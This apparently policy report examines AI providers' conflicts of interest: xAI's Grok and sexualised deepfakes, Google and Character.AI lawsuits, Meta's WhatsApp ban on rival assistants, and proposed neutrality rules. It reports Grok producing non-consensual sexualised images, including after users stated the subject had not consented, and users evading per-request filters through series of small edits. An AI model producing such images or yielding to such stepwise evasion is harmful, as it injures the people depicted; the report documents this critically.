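The January 8 step drew anger because it appeared to turn the abuse into a paid feature. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reports that critics called it "insulting". Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, describes X's defence that charging stops anonymous users from abusing the tool. Payment does make people easier to trace, but X could more simply have switched off the editing of other people's photos until it had working safeguards.

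The August policy comes from SpaceX's AI business, now called SpaceXSI (2026). Its explicit ban on undressing people improves the wording, but vague wording doesn't explain what happened in January, since the ban on sexualising children was already clear.

The restrictions reduced the problem but did not end it. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, and examined the roughly 50,000 in which Grok made an image. About 3% produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. That is far below the January rates, but the researchers used a narrower definition, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Most of these images targeted one person, and almost a quarter of the targets were private individuals. Users often obtained the images through a series of small edits to clothing or pose, which a filter that checks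 one request at a time will probably miss. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the subject hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### Regulators' findings so far

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok on January 10 and 11. The British media regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. British law covers social networks such as X but barely covers images that a chatbot makes for one user in private, so Ofcom said it couldn't investigate illegal images made in the standalone Grok app. In October it narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists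 the case as open, with no findings yet. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

On January 26, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviewed X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The case was still pending in early December, the week an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

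A Dutch court moved sooner than either regulator. On March 26 the Amsterdam District Court ordered X and xAI to stop generating and distributing undressed images of Dutch residents without their consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could use it to make illegal images. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) reports that the companies pointed to their safeguards, but screenshots from Offlimits, the Dutch group that sued, showed that the safeguards didn't reliably work. The penalty for disobeying the order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

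Canada's privacy commissioner published findings in June in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The commissioner can't impose fines under PIPEDA and used the case to ask for that power. Britain's data protection regulator and California's attorney general have opened their own investigations.

### Did xAI go easier on X?

xAI had a strong reason to be lenient. X's head of product announced on January 6 that engagement had reached a record, and daily downloads of the Grok app between January 1 and 19 ran 72% above the same period in December. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. That is still only a suspicion, and the figures don't show that anyone delayed a restriction to protect them.

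Insiders described xAI as permissive everywhere, not just on X. For *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. They reported that Musk pressed staff on a metric called "user active seconds", and that by summer 2025 xAI had stopped telling workers to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's outputs. One worker had been seeing requests to undress people since that spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. So Grok was already complying with such requests before X's users could edit photos in public threads. Another former employee said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

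This suggests that xAI's philosophy explains its safety enforcement better than favouritism does. After January 14, xAI left its own app less restricted than Grok on X, whereas a company mainly trying to shield its social network would presumably have done the reverse. However, both products belong to the same group, so the comparison can't show how xAI would have treated an outside customer.

Weak moderation also explains part of it. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers reported non-consensual nude images on X and none were removed within three weeks, while copyright complaints got similar images removed quickly. X handled this kind of abuse badly even when no AI product was involved. Its filters also mostly matched uploads against databases of known abuse images, so they couldn't recognise an image Grok had just generated.

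Haste is another possible explanation. xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and three senior employees responsible for safety announced their departures in early December, the month the editing feature launched on X. X's safety staff had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce sexual images of children, and two people said they had trouble finding out which xAI team to tell. These accounts come mostly from anonymous former employees, some of whom may have left unhappy, but the January images support the warnings.

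Common ownership probably mattered most because it left no second company to object. If X had bought its image model from an independent lab, that lab would have had its own reputation and legal exposure to protect, and it could have threatened to cut X off. If xAI had sold Grok to an independent social network, the network could have refused to switch the feature on. With Musk in charge of both halves of one company, neither half could overrule the other. That is a drawback of integration even if xAI would have been just as lax with any other customer.

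### What Google had to do with Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, many invented by other users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in 2021 after leaving Google, which had declined to release a chatbot they built there. In May 2023, Character.AI announced that it would run on Google's cloud. In November, Reuters reported that Google was negotiating to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the company.

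In August 2024 Google hired both of Character.AI's founders and some of their researchers, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. The Wall Street Journal put the payment at about $2.7 billion. Much of the money reportedly went to buy out Character.AI's investors, and Google apparently took no shares. If so, Google had a weaker motive to protect the app than the size of the payment suggests. If Character.AI had closed the next day, Google would have kept the staff and the licence and lost only a cloud customer.

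Google's connection to the app soon drew it into lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York later sued over harms including self-harm and the suicide of a 13-year-old girl.

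Google argued that it was a separate company that had never designed or managed Character.AI's product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the claims against it. She found it plausible that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed to the underlying model and helped to integrate it. She also let Garcia argue that Google had aided the harm by supplying computing power when it knew of the danger, because its own staff had earlier raised concerns about similar chatbots. A judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google knew or did any of this.

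In January 2026 Character.AI and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled the cases in the other three states, so no court decided the claims. They didn't disclose the terms, and a settlement can reflect the cost and publicity of a trial as much as the merits of the claims.

### What Google could have enforced

Character.AI trained its own models, and after its 2024 deal with Google it said it would rely more on models from other developers. Google therefore wasn't its model provider in the ordinary sense, and the usage policy for Gemini gave Google no obvious control over what Character.AI's chatbots told children.

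Google's cloud contract with Character.AI gave it a way to enforce safety, at least in principle. Cloud companies occasionally drop a customer over content. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, saying that Parler hadn't dealt with threats of violence. But a cloud company usually can't see what its customers' software is doing, and cutting off a chatbot with millions of users over conversations it hasn't read would be drastic. Google knew about the lawsuits by late 2024, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for the following year. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, thirteen months after Garcia sued.

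Google also runs the Play Store, where Character.AI carried a Teen rating even after Apple had raised its own to 17+. The rating is weak evidence of special leniency, because Grok also had a Teen rating on Google Play in January 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), and Google had no comparable deal with xAI. Ratings on Google Play come largely from a questionnaire that developers fill in, so a lax system explains both ratings.

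Most of the harm alleged in the Florida case also happened before the August 2024 deal, so that payment can't explain any failure to act at the time. Google's cloud contract was already in place, but there is no public evidence that Google considered enforcing anything against Character.AI, or that it held back because of its interests.

### Looking for an outside customer

A fair comparison would need an independent company that used the same provider's model and produced similar content. The nearest example is Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the bear, which explained how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes. OpenAI confirmed within about a day of the report that it had suspended FoloToy. The company put the bear back on sale later that month, apparently with OpenAI's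 models again.

OpenAI treated its own product differently earlier that year. In April 2025 TechCrunch found that ChatGPT would write erotica for accounts registered to minors. OpenAI called this a bug and said it was rolling out a fix, while ChatGPT stayed online. Suspending FoloToy while fixing ChatGPT is what one would expect from a biased provider, but an unbiased one might have done the same, because OpenAI could change ChatGPT directly but not FoloToy's software. Shutting down ChatGPT would also have hurt hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the fault.

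An older case is evidence to the contrary. In 2021 OpenAI found that players of AI Dungeon, a text game by the start-up Latitude, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately, Latitude added a filter, and the game kept its access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave this outside customer a chance to fix its product, as it did with ChatGPT four years later.

No such comparison is possible for xAI, because there is no public record of it suspending, or declining to suspend, a developer whose application used Grok to undress people. The first restriction on X came eight days after Musk's post, while OpenAI suspended FoloToy in about one day. But the two companies have very different attitudes to sexual content, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of how xAI treats its own products compared with other people's.

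### What enforcement reports leave out

Published enforcement data can't settle the matter either. OpenAI's reports on malicious use describe selected cases in which it banned accounts for activity such as scams and propaganda campaigns. It also publishes how many reports it sends to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation. That number, which combines ChatGPT and the API, rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives totals for banned accounts and successful appeals, also without separating users of Claude's own apps from developers and their customers.

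X publishes a lot about moderation because European law requires it, but Vergnolle found that its risk reports left out Grok. This shows how a company can avoid scrutiny by deciding what counts as part of its service. Because one group owns both the network and the model, no outside customer had a contract that would have forced the group to address whether the reports should cover Grok.

A useful report would give, for each kind of serious violation, the number of confirmed cases, the median time from first warning to restriction, and the share of cases that ended in suspension. It would separate these figures for the provider's own products, companies it has a financial interest in, and everyone else. Providers would have to adjust for the number of users, or ChatGPT would look worse than any start-up just because more people use it. They must already have most of this information, since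 they need it to handle appeals.

Regulators could require companies to provide this information instead of waiting for them to volunteer it. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. Those orders cover the companies' own chatbots, not how the companies treat developers who build chatbots on their models.

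## WhatsApp: Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants

In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let competing AI assistants back onto WhatsApp, its messaging app, free of charge. The Commission issued the order before finishing its investigation into whether Meta had broken the law.

Meta trains its own models and offers its own assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp. The companies it excluded, including OpenAI and Microsoft, already had models and wanted to reach WhatsApp's users, whereas Windsurf and Cursor needed another company's model. Meta's conflict of interest resembles Anthropic's or OpenAI's, except that Meta controlled access to customers rather than to a model.

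### From free access to a ban

Companies use the WhatsApp for Business API to connect their software to WhatsApp, for example to send order notifications or answer customers' questions. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, by the competition law scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026), draws the following history from the Commission's full decision. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. Luzia, a Spanish AI assistant, launched on it in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. People could message ChatGPT much as they would a friend. From November 2024 the assistants' replies counted as service messages, which Meta didn't charge for.

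Meta pre-installed Meta AI in WhatsApp in March 2025. That July, the Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was imposing the assistant on its users. Meta therefore already had its own assistant in WhatsApp when it changed its API terms on October 15, 2025, to exclude general-purpose AI assistants.

According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the ban covered companies whose main offering was AI. A travel agency could keep a chatbot that answered questions about bookings, but OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from January 15, 2026.

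Meta's terms for competing assistants in Europe then changed several times.

| Period | Terms for competing assistants |
|---|---|
| November 2024 to October 14, 2025 | Free replies |
| October 15, 2025, to January 14, 2026 | No new assistants; existing ones could stay |
| January 15 to March 3, 2026 | Banned |
| From March 4 | €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country |
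| From May 13 | Free for a month, during talks with the Commission |
| From June | Free, by order of the Commission |

### Orders in Italy, Brazil and Brussels

The Italian Competition Authority acted first. It added the new terms to its investigation in November 2025 and ordered Meta to suspend them on December 24, three weeks before existing assistants would have had to leave WhatsApp. According to its *A576* (2025), it did so because the ban could limit market access and technical development in AI chatbots, and might cause irreparable harm before the investigation ended. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, suspended the policy in Brazil in January 2026, with fines of R$250,000 a day.

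The Commission opened its own case on December 4, 2025. It then sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal letter that sets out preliminary findings so that the company can answer them. The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) is dated February 9. Teresa Ribera (2026), the EU's competition chief, gave the letter's date as March 6 in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. She must have misspoken, because she also said that Meta offered paid access after receiving the letter, and Meta made that offer on March 4.

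In April the Commission sent a second statement, about the fee, and extended its case to Italy. It issued the order on June 9. Meta had five working days to restore the terms from before October 15, and must keep them until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, it could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue, plus daily penalties.

### Acting before the verdict

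The order came less than eight months after Meta changed its rules. Ordinary EU investigations of this type last almost four years on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*, and the Google Shopping investigation took seven years.

The Commission could move quickly because it used interim measures, temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues. To impose them, it has to show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It doesn't have to prove its whole case, so the June order doesn't establish that Meta broke the law.

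The Commission rarely uses this power. It last did so in 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in its contracts with six large customers. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) dates the Broadcom decision to 2009, apparently a misprint. WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* apparently repeats the error, reporting that the Commission hadn't used the power in 17 years. Ribera gave the correct year in her speech.

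### Why the Commission thought it had to act

The Commission's case starts from its preliminary finding that Meta, mainly through WhatsApp, had dominated the market for consumer communication apps in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe explains that the finding relies on WhatsApp's large user base and on network effects. People use the app their friends use, which makes it hard for them to leave and for new competitors to enter the market.

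The Commission then treated the October ban as a refusal of access to something Meta had built for other companies and already opened to them. It considered the March fee equivalent to the ban. Ribera said the fee was economically unsustainable for competitors, but gave no figures.

A rough calculation supports her. An assistant that sends one user ten replies a day would owe Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 a month for that user. At the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 200-token reply costs about 0.6 cents to generate, so even Meta's lowest fee was at least eight times the price of the reply. A company that charges a monthly subscription might be able to pay the fee if its users wrote rarely, but a free assistant could hardly do so, and it has to compete with Meta AI, which is also free. The fee looks a lot like a margin squeeze, though the Commission didn't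 need to call it one after classing it as a refusal.

The argument for urgency is that assistants improve and spread by gaining users, so excluding rivals for a few months at this stage could decide which assistants win. Ribera warned that the market "could have tipped" by the end of a normal investigation. This is the least certain part of the reasoning, since ChatGPT became the best-known assistant without WhatsApp and would probably have remained so. The harm is more plausible for small companies without a famous app, some of which complained. The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) lists the makers of the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor among the complainants.

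### Meta's defence

Meta first argued that the assistants overloaded a tool designed for something else. Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025) quotes a Meta spokesperson saying in December 2025 that chatbots "put a strain on our systems". Anthropic gave a similar reason for charging OpenClaw's users, and the argument has the same weakness here. Meta banned a kind of product when it could have limited the number of messages for all businesses, so a small assistant with little traffic had to leave while a large retailer's busy chatbot could stay. By March Meta was willing to carry the assistants' messages for a fee, which suggests the strain was at least manageable.

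Meta also argued that AI companies don't need WhatsApp because they have their own apps and websites, through which the big ones reach huge numbers of people. The Commission rejected this argument and the one about technical strain, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which summarises the Commission's full decision, published on October 20.

Since June, Meta has stressed that it is unfair to give OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a paid product. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes Meta's complaint that the order is "subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The complaint is partly misleading, because replying to a user was free under the old terms. But free replies probably made commercial sense to Meta because ordinary businesses also buy other kinds of message,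 such as notifications and advertising. A company whose assistant only answers questions would pay nothing. Meta therefore has a reasonable case for charging some fee, but a much weaker one for a total ban or for the fee it chose.

### Whether access has to be indispensable

The legal dispute is about how badly competitors must need a platform before its owner has to let them in. In *Bronner*, the source of the strict test, a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice found no duty to share it, because the small publisher could still sell its paper by post and through shops and kiosks. Meta would probably win under that test, since ChatGPT can likewise reach users through apps and websites.

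The Android Auto ruling gives the Commission a way around this. Enel, an Italian energy company, had an app for finding and reserving electric car chargers, and in 2018 it asked Google to make the app work on Android Auto. Google refused, at first because it had no template (a ready-made design for connecting apps) for that kind of app, and later citing security and limited resources. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. When an Italian court asked for guidance, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that a refusal can be abusive even if access isn't indispensable, provided that the owner developed the platform for other companies to use, access makes the app more attractive to consumers, and the refusal could hinder competition. Google's refusal could still be abusive even if Enel and its competitors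 had kept growing without access.

Schrepel found that the WhatsApp order is the first Commission decision to rely on this reasoning. The Commission wrote that "access does not need to be indispensable", because Meta had built the API for others and opened it to them. In several older cases where a dominant company stopped supplying an existing customer, the Commission and the courts counted the earlier supply as one factor within the strict approach. In the WhatsApp order, the Commission used Meta's earlier openness to decide that the strict test didn't apply.

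Lawyers disagree about how far this will hold. Steptoe, writing before the full decision came out, expected the main case to depend on whether the API is indispensable to the assistants or merely useful. Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* concludes that dominant owners of open platforms can no longer defend a refusal by arguing that access isn't indispensable, though regulators still have to show that the refusal could harm competition. The text of the Android Auto ruling favours Ashurst's reading. The effect on competition will probably be the hardest issue for the Commission, because a market in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot all do well without WhatsApp doesn't look foreclosed.

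Another objection, from Farrell and Weiser, is that some owners will never open a platform that they can't later close. The Commission answered that Meta had already decided to invest and to grant access, so the order couldn't discourage that investment. That is true of WhatsApp, but other owners will read the decision before they decide whether to invest in and open their own platforms. The Android Auto ruling reduces the problem by letting owners refuse access for security or technical reasons and ask for appropriate payment that takes into account their costs and a fair return.

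The zero price is therefore the part of the order most open to challenge. Schrepel finds no precedent for it in the Commission's orders against abuse of dominance, and notes that the Commission left open what fee would be lawful. The Commission's best answer is that interim measures are meant to preserve the earlier situation, and Meta itself had previously charged nothing. Ribera said that the order only required Meta to go back to its old practice. A final decision could still let Meta charge a fee.

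### The appeal

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order, so a company that wants it suspended in the meantime has to ask the court separately. IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, did this in 2001 when the Commission ordered it to license its way of organising the data. The court suspended the order within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and didn't think the harm was irreparable, and the Commission eventually withdrew the order. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this defeat partly explains why the Commission didn't use the power again for almost two decades.

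The court hasn't yet ruled on Meta's appeal, and the main investigation has no deadline. Shortly after the five working days had passed, Steptoe noted that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access.

### Dominance in an older market

Meta clearly doesn't dominate AI, but the Commission only had to show dominance in messaging, where habits change slowly and WhatsApp had led for years before any AI assistant appeared on it.

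Windsurf probably could not have made a similar complaint about Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic was probably not dominant, and EU law lets a company that is not dominant choose its customers, whatever its motive.

An order against Meta was also easier to write. Meta had published its old terms and changed them on a known date, so the Commission could tell it to restore them. Restoring Windsurf's supply of Claude would have taken scarce computing capacity from Anthropic's other customers, and a regulator would have had to decide whether that was fair.

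The companies most exposed to this kind of order are therefore those that own both AI products and an older platform that people find hard to leave. Google is the obvious candidate after Meta. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that in July 2026 the Commission set binding requirements for how Google treats competing AI assistants on Android. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, though, and none of that law's duties fitted the WhatsApp dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic own no older platform of this kind.

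## Neutrality rules for model access

A neutrality rule prohibits a provider from discriminating unreasonably among similarly situated customers, including its own products. The Commission could act against Meta because Meta dominated messaging, but a neutrality rule would bind OpenAI and Anthropic without anyone having to prove dominance. Lawmakers have imposed such rules on railways, telephone companies and, at times, internet providers. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that English courts have held innkeepers to a similar duty since at least the fourteenth century. Their paper includes a draft statute for AI models, and much of its effect would depend on the wording.

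### Who the draft covers

The main clause forbids a provider from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably among similarly situated customers in its charges or practices. Charges include discounts and free trials. Practices include speed, rate limits, reliability and access to particular model versions, so a slow queue or a late release could break the rule, as could a refusal to sell.

The clause covers all customers, expressly including companies that the provider owns, has invested in or partners with, and companies that have invested in the provider. OpenAI therefore couldn't use an investment to justify special treatment of Harvey or Microsoft. The list omits companies in which the provider's executives hold personal stakes, so Sam Altman's stake in Retro wouldn't by itself put Retro on it.

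Ramzanali and Rajan want the rule to cover the provider's own applications, but the draft refers to *customers* that the provider owns or operates. Claude Code is a product, not a customer, so Anthropic could argue that a court should compare its treatment of Cursor only with its treatment of other outside companies. Congress could close this gap by adding a few words.

The draft's definitions are too broad. It covers anyone who offers a foundation model across state lines, with no minimum size, and it defines a foundation model as roughly any AI component that turns inputs into outputs. That would include a five-person company selling speech recognition. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill against self-preferencing that Congress never passed, would have applied only to platforms that regulators had designated. A new lab can hardly harm anyone by giving its first customers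 a special deal, and stopping it would mostly help the established labs.

### The specific bans

The draft also lists things that a provider may not do at all:

- sell model access in a bundle with a product that isn't needed to provide the model;
- favour its affiliates when computing capacity is short;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once;
- use non-public business information from an outside app to compete with that app;
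- make access conditional on any of these practices.

None of these bans contains the word "unreasonable", so a provider couldn't defend itself by showing that it had a good reason. This strictness suits the ban on using customers' information, which resembles Amazon's 2022 commitment to the European Commission. That ban would stop a product team from studying customers' token volumes before deciding what to build.

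The ban on bundles goes too far. Anthropic's Max plan combines access to Claude with Claude Code, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT plans that include Codex. Neither coding agent is needed to provide the model, so on a literal reading both plans would be illegal. This would end the OpenClaw dispute, but only by eliminating the flat-rate plan. Ramzanali and Rajan say they worry that providers will force customers to buy other products, and banning that would be enough.

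Providers would also have to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service and on who gets priority. Published discounts would help a developer find out whether a competitor pays less, but they would also let the three leading providers see immediately when one of them undercut the others. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that buyers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete, and prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Providers could report their discounts confidentially to a regulator instead.

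### When a rival buys the customer

Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have prevented Anthropic from curtailing Windsurf's access to Claude. It probably would have, but their wording makes this less certain than it could be. They modelled the main clause on section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which bars telephone companies from unreasonable discrimination in connection with "like communication service", but replaced that phrase with "similarly situated customers".

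The change matters because the new phrase bases the comparison on the buyers instead of what they buy. Windsurf and Cursor bought the same service from Anthropic, but Anthropic could argue that a company about to join OpenAI is not "similarly situated" to an independent one. The draft defines neither that term nor "unreasonable".

American transport law rejected a similar argument in 1911, when the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped railways from charging different rates according to who owned the freight. But a lab can distil a competitor's model from the model's answers, whereas shipping freight doesn't help its owner build a competing railway. Ownership is therefore a better reason for different treatment in model access than in rail freight, at least if the new owner is likely to distil the model.

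Anthropic's other explanation was that it was saving scarce capacity for lasting partnerships. The draft forbids a provider to favour companies with which it has a "partnership" when capacity is short. If a long-term supply contract counts as a partnership, Anthropic would have been admitting to conduct the draft forbids.

OpenAI would have had a stronger case for dropping Cursor because Elon Musk had admitted that xAI distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have distinguished SpaceX from Microsoft by conduct as well as ownership. A court would then have had to decide whether refusing supply was unreasonable when contractual safeguards might have been enough. The companies' December agreement suggests that the safeguards were enough.

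Courts might also read "unreasonable" in a way that helps providers. In *Orloff v. FCC* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld the telephone regulator's conclusion that Verizon Wireless could reasonably give discounts only to customers who haggled, partly because unhappy customers could switch to a competing network. AI providers would make the same argument about developers. A rule meant to work without proof of market power could then end up requiring it.

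### Restricted releases and the security exception

The draft doesn't require a provider to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or those on government sanctions and security lists. It also makes an exception for complying with the law.

The exception for security contains a drafting mistake. The statute lists things that it doesn't require a provider to do, including to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Taken literally, this frees providers from any duty to prevent abuse, but doesn't permit them to discriminate in order to prevent it. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly meant to permit such discrimination, since their paper calls for exceptions for misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

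Even with that mistake corrected, the exception could excuse much of what the rule prohibits. The provider wouldn't have to show that a restriction was necessary, or that it held its own product to the same standard. OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex for 19 days before adding it to the API, but gave GitHub Copilot access after four days. The main clause covers such a delay because it mentions the availability of model versions. But OpenAI could answer that open API access would have let attackers automate their use of the model, and that defense would probably succeed. Under a narrower exception, OpenAI would also have to explain why it delayed access for another tool that identified its users as well as Copilot does.

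Providers can describe many refusals of access as security measures, including those aimed at distillation, shared logins and heavy automated traffic. They also hold most of the evidence about misuse. The failed American bill on self-preferencing would have required platforms to prove that their conduct was necessary to protect safety or security and tailored to that purpose. Applying that test to model access would leave real safety restrictions in place.

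Enforcing neutrality through lawsuits could push a provider to release a dangerous model too widely or too soon. Anthropic could easily have justified restricting Claude Mythos Preview, but it would have had more trouble defending its choice of each partner in court. Congress could reduce this risk by letting providers restrict a new model at once and justify the restriction within a month or two. Even without a lawsuit, the draft's transparency duties would have required Anthropic to publish its policy on refusing access, which it didn't do in April. A small security company might then have known whether it had any chance of getting access.

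### Neutral Inference

Gaston Besanson and Marcelo Celani, of Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, propose a more targeted rule in *The Inference Bottleneck*. They call it Neutral Inference, after the term for running a trained model to answer requests. It would apply to a provider only if three conditions held:

1. Downstream products rely on the provider's service, and switching would mean substantial re-engineering or a measurable loss in cost, quality or legal compliance.
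2. The provider also sells applications that compete with its API customers.
3. The provider can disadvantage those customers without changing its prices, for example by slowing their requests or withholding features.

Every large provider meets the last two conditions, so the first decides who is covered. Whether a provider meets it also depends on the product. A Forrester analyst moved OpenClaw from Claude to a Chinese model and saved money, so the condition probably isn't met for personal assistants. Coding tools come closer, since Windsurf had trouble keeping users happy without Claude. Besanson and Celani don't say how large the loss must be or how many products it must affect, and a regulator would face long arguments about both. But their approach would exempt small labs, and a regulator wouldn't have to define a market and prove dominance in it.

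A covered provider would have to give outside customers service roughly as fast and reliable as its own applications get, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. It would also have to offer similar buyers fair and non-discriminatory terms and provide a quick way to settle disputes.

The provider would also have to keep routing records. When a user asks an AI assistant to book a hotel, for example, the record would show which booking services the model could have chosen, which one it picked, and whether a business deal affected the list or the ranking. It would not reveal the model's reasoning. The Vanderbilt draft has no equivalent requirement, though this kind of favouritism will become more important as people let agents make choices for them.

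### Auditing for a slowdown

Auditors compare the provider's own applications with outside customers in the same region, at the same load and on the same service tier. They repeatedly measure how long replies take, how often requests fail and how often the provider refuses requests because a customer has reached a limit. They look especially at the slowest replies, using the times within which 95% and 99% of replies arrive (the 95th and 99th percentiles). Besanson and Celani suggest flagging any gap of more than about 15% that persists over a rolling seven-day window, unless the provider has documented an objective reason for it.

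Suppose 95% of replies to the provider's own coding agent arrive within eight seconds. With the 15% threshold that Besanson and Celani offer as an example, the audit would flag an outside tool whose figure stayed above 9.2 seconds. A figure of 9.1 seconds would pass indefinitely, so a provider that knew the threshold could keep outside tools just below it. An agent job with 200 consecutive replies of eight seconds each would take about 27 minutes, and a 14% slowdown would add almost four minutes, so a lower threshold might suit agents better.

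Differences in refusal rates are harder to detect because refusals are rare. If the provider refuses 1% of its own application's requests and 1.15% of an outsider's, the outsider's rate is 15% higher. Auditors would need roughly 74,000 requests from each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that difference from random variation. A popular application could supply that many, but a start-up with a few hundred users might not.

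The provider's own application can also be faster for legitimate reasons. It may run close to the model's servers, or reuse cached results more often, as Claude Code seems to. Besanson and Celani would control for location and network layout and examine the remaining gap. Auditors would also have to send both sides the same prompts with the same amount of text already cached, or they would mistake a well-designed harness for favouritism.

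Besanson and Celani don't report having run an audit. Public speed tests, such as those by Artificial Analysis, compare different companies' APIs, so they can't show whether a provider favours its own application. An outsider can time a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, but can't see which queue the provider put the request in. A full audit therefore needs the provider's cooperation or a legal power to inspect its logs. Logs of real traffic are also more reliable than test requests, which a provider could recognise and answer promptly.

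Capacity favouritism has already occurred in cloud computing, one level below foundation models. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC finding that a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for advanced chips so that it could serve an AI developer it had partnered with. The FTC found this by demanding information from the companies. An audit of response times would also have missed most of the cases at AI labs, which involved a refusal, a price or a late release. The duty to offer fair terms would have to cover those cases.

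### The law in December 2026

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already contains several duties of this kind. It bans gatekeepers from favoring their own products and services in rankings and from using business users' non-public data to compete with them. The DMA applies only to designated services. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) counted seven gatekeepers with 23 such services. The gatekeepers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and none of the services was a chatbot or a model API. The rules do cover AI features built into designated services such as Google Search.

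The Commission concluded that the DMA didn't need amending. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe this as a decision not to extend it to generative AI services, but the Commission said it would assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants, an existing DMA category in which no service has yet been designated. Designating ChatGPT as a virtual assistant would regulate the assistant but wouldn't necessarily affect the API through which OpenAI sells its models to developers.

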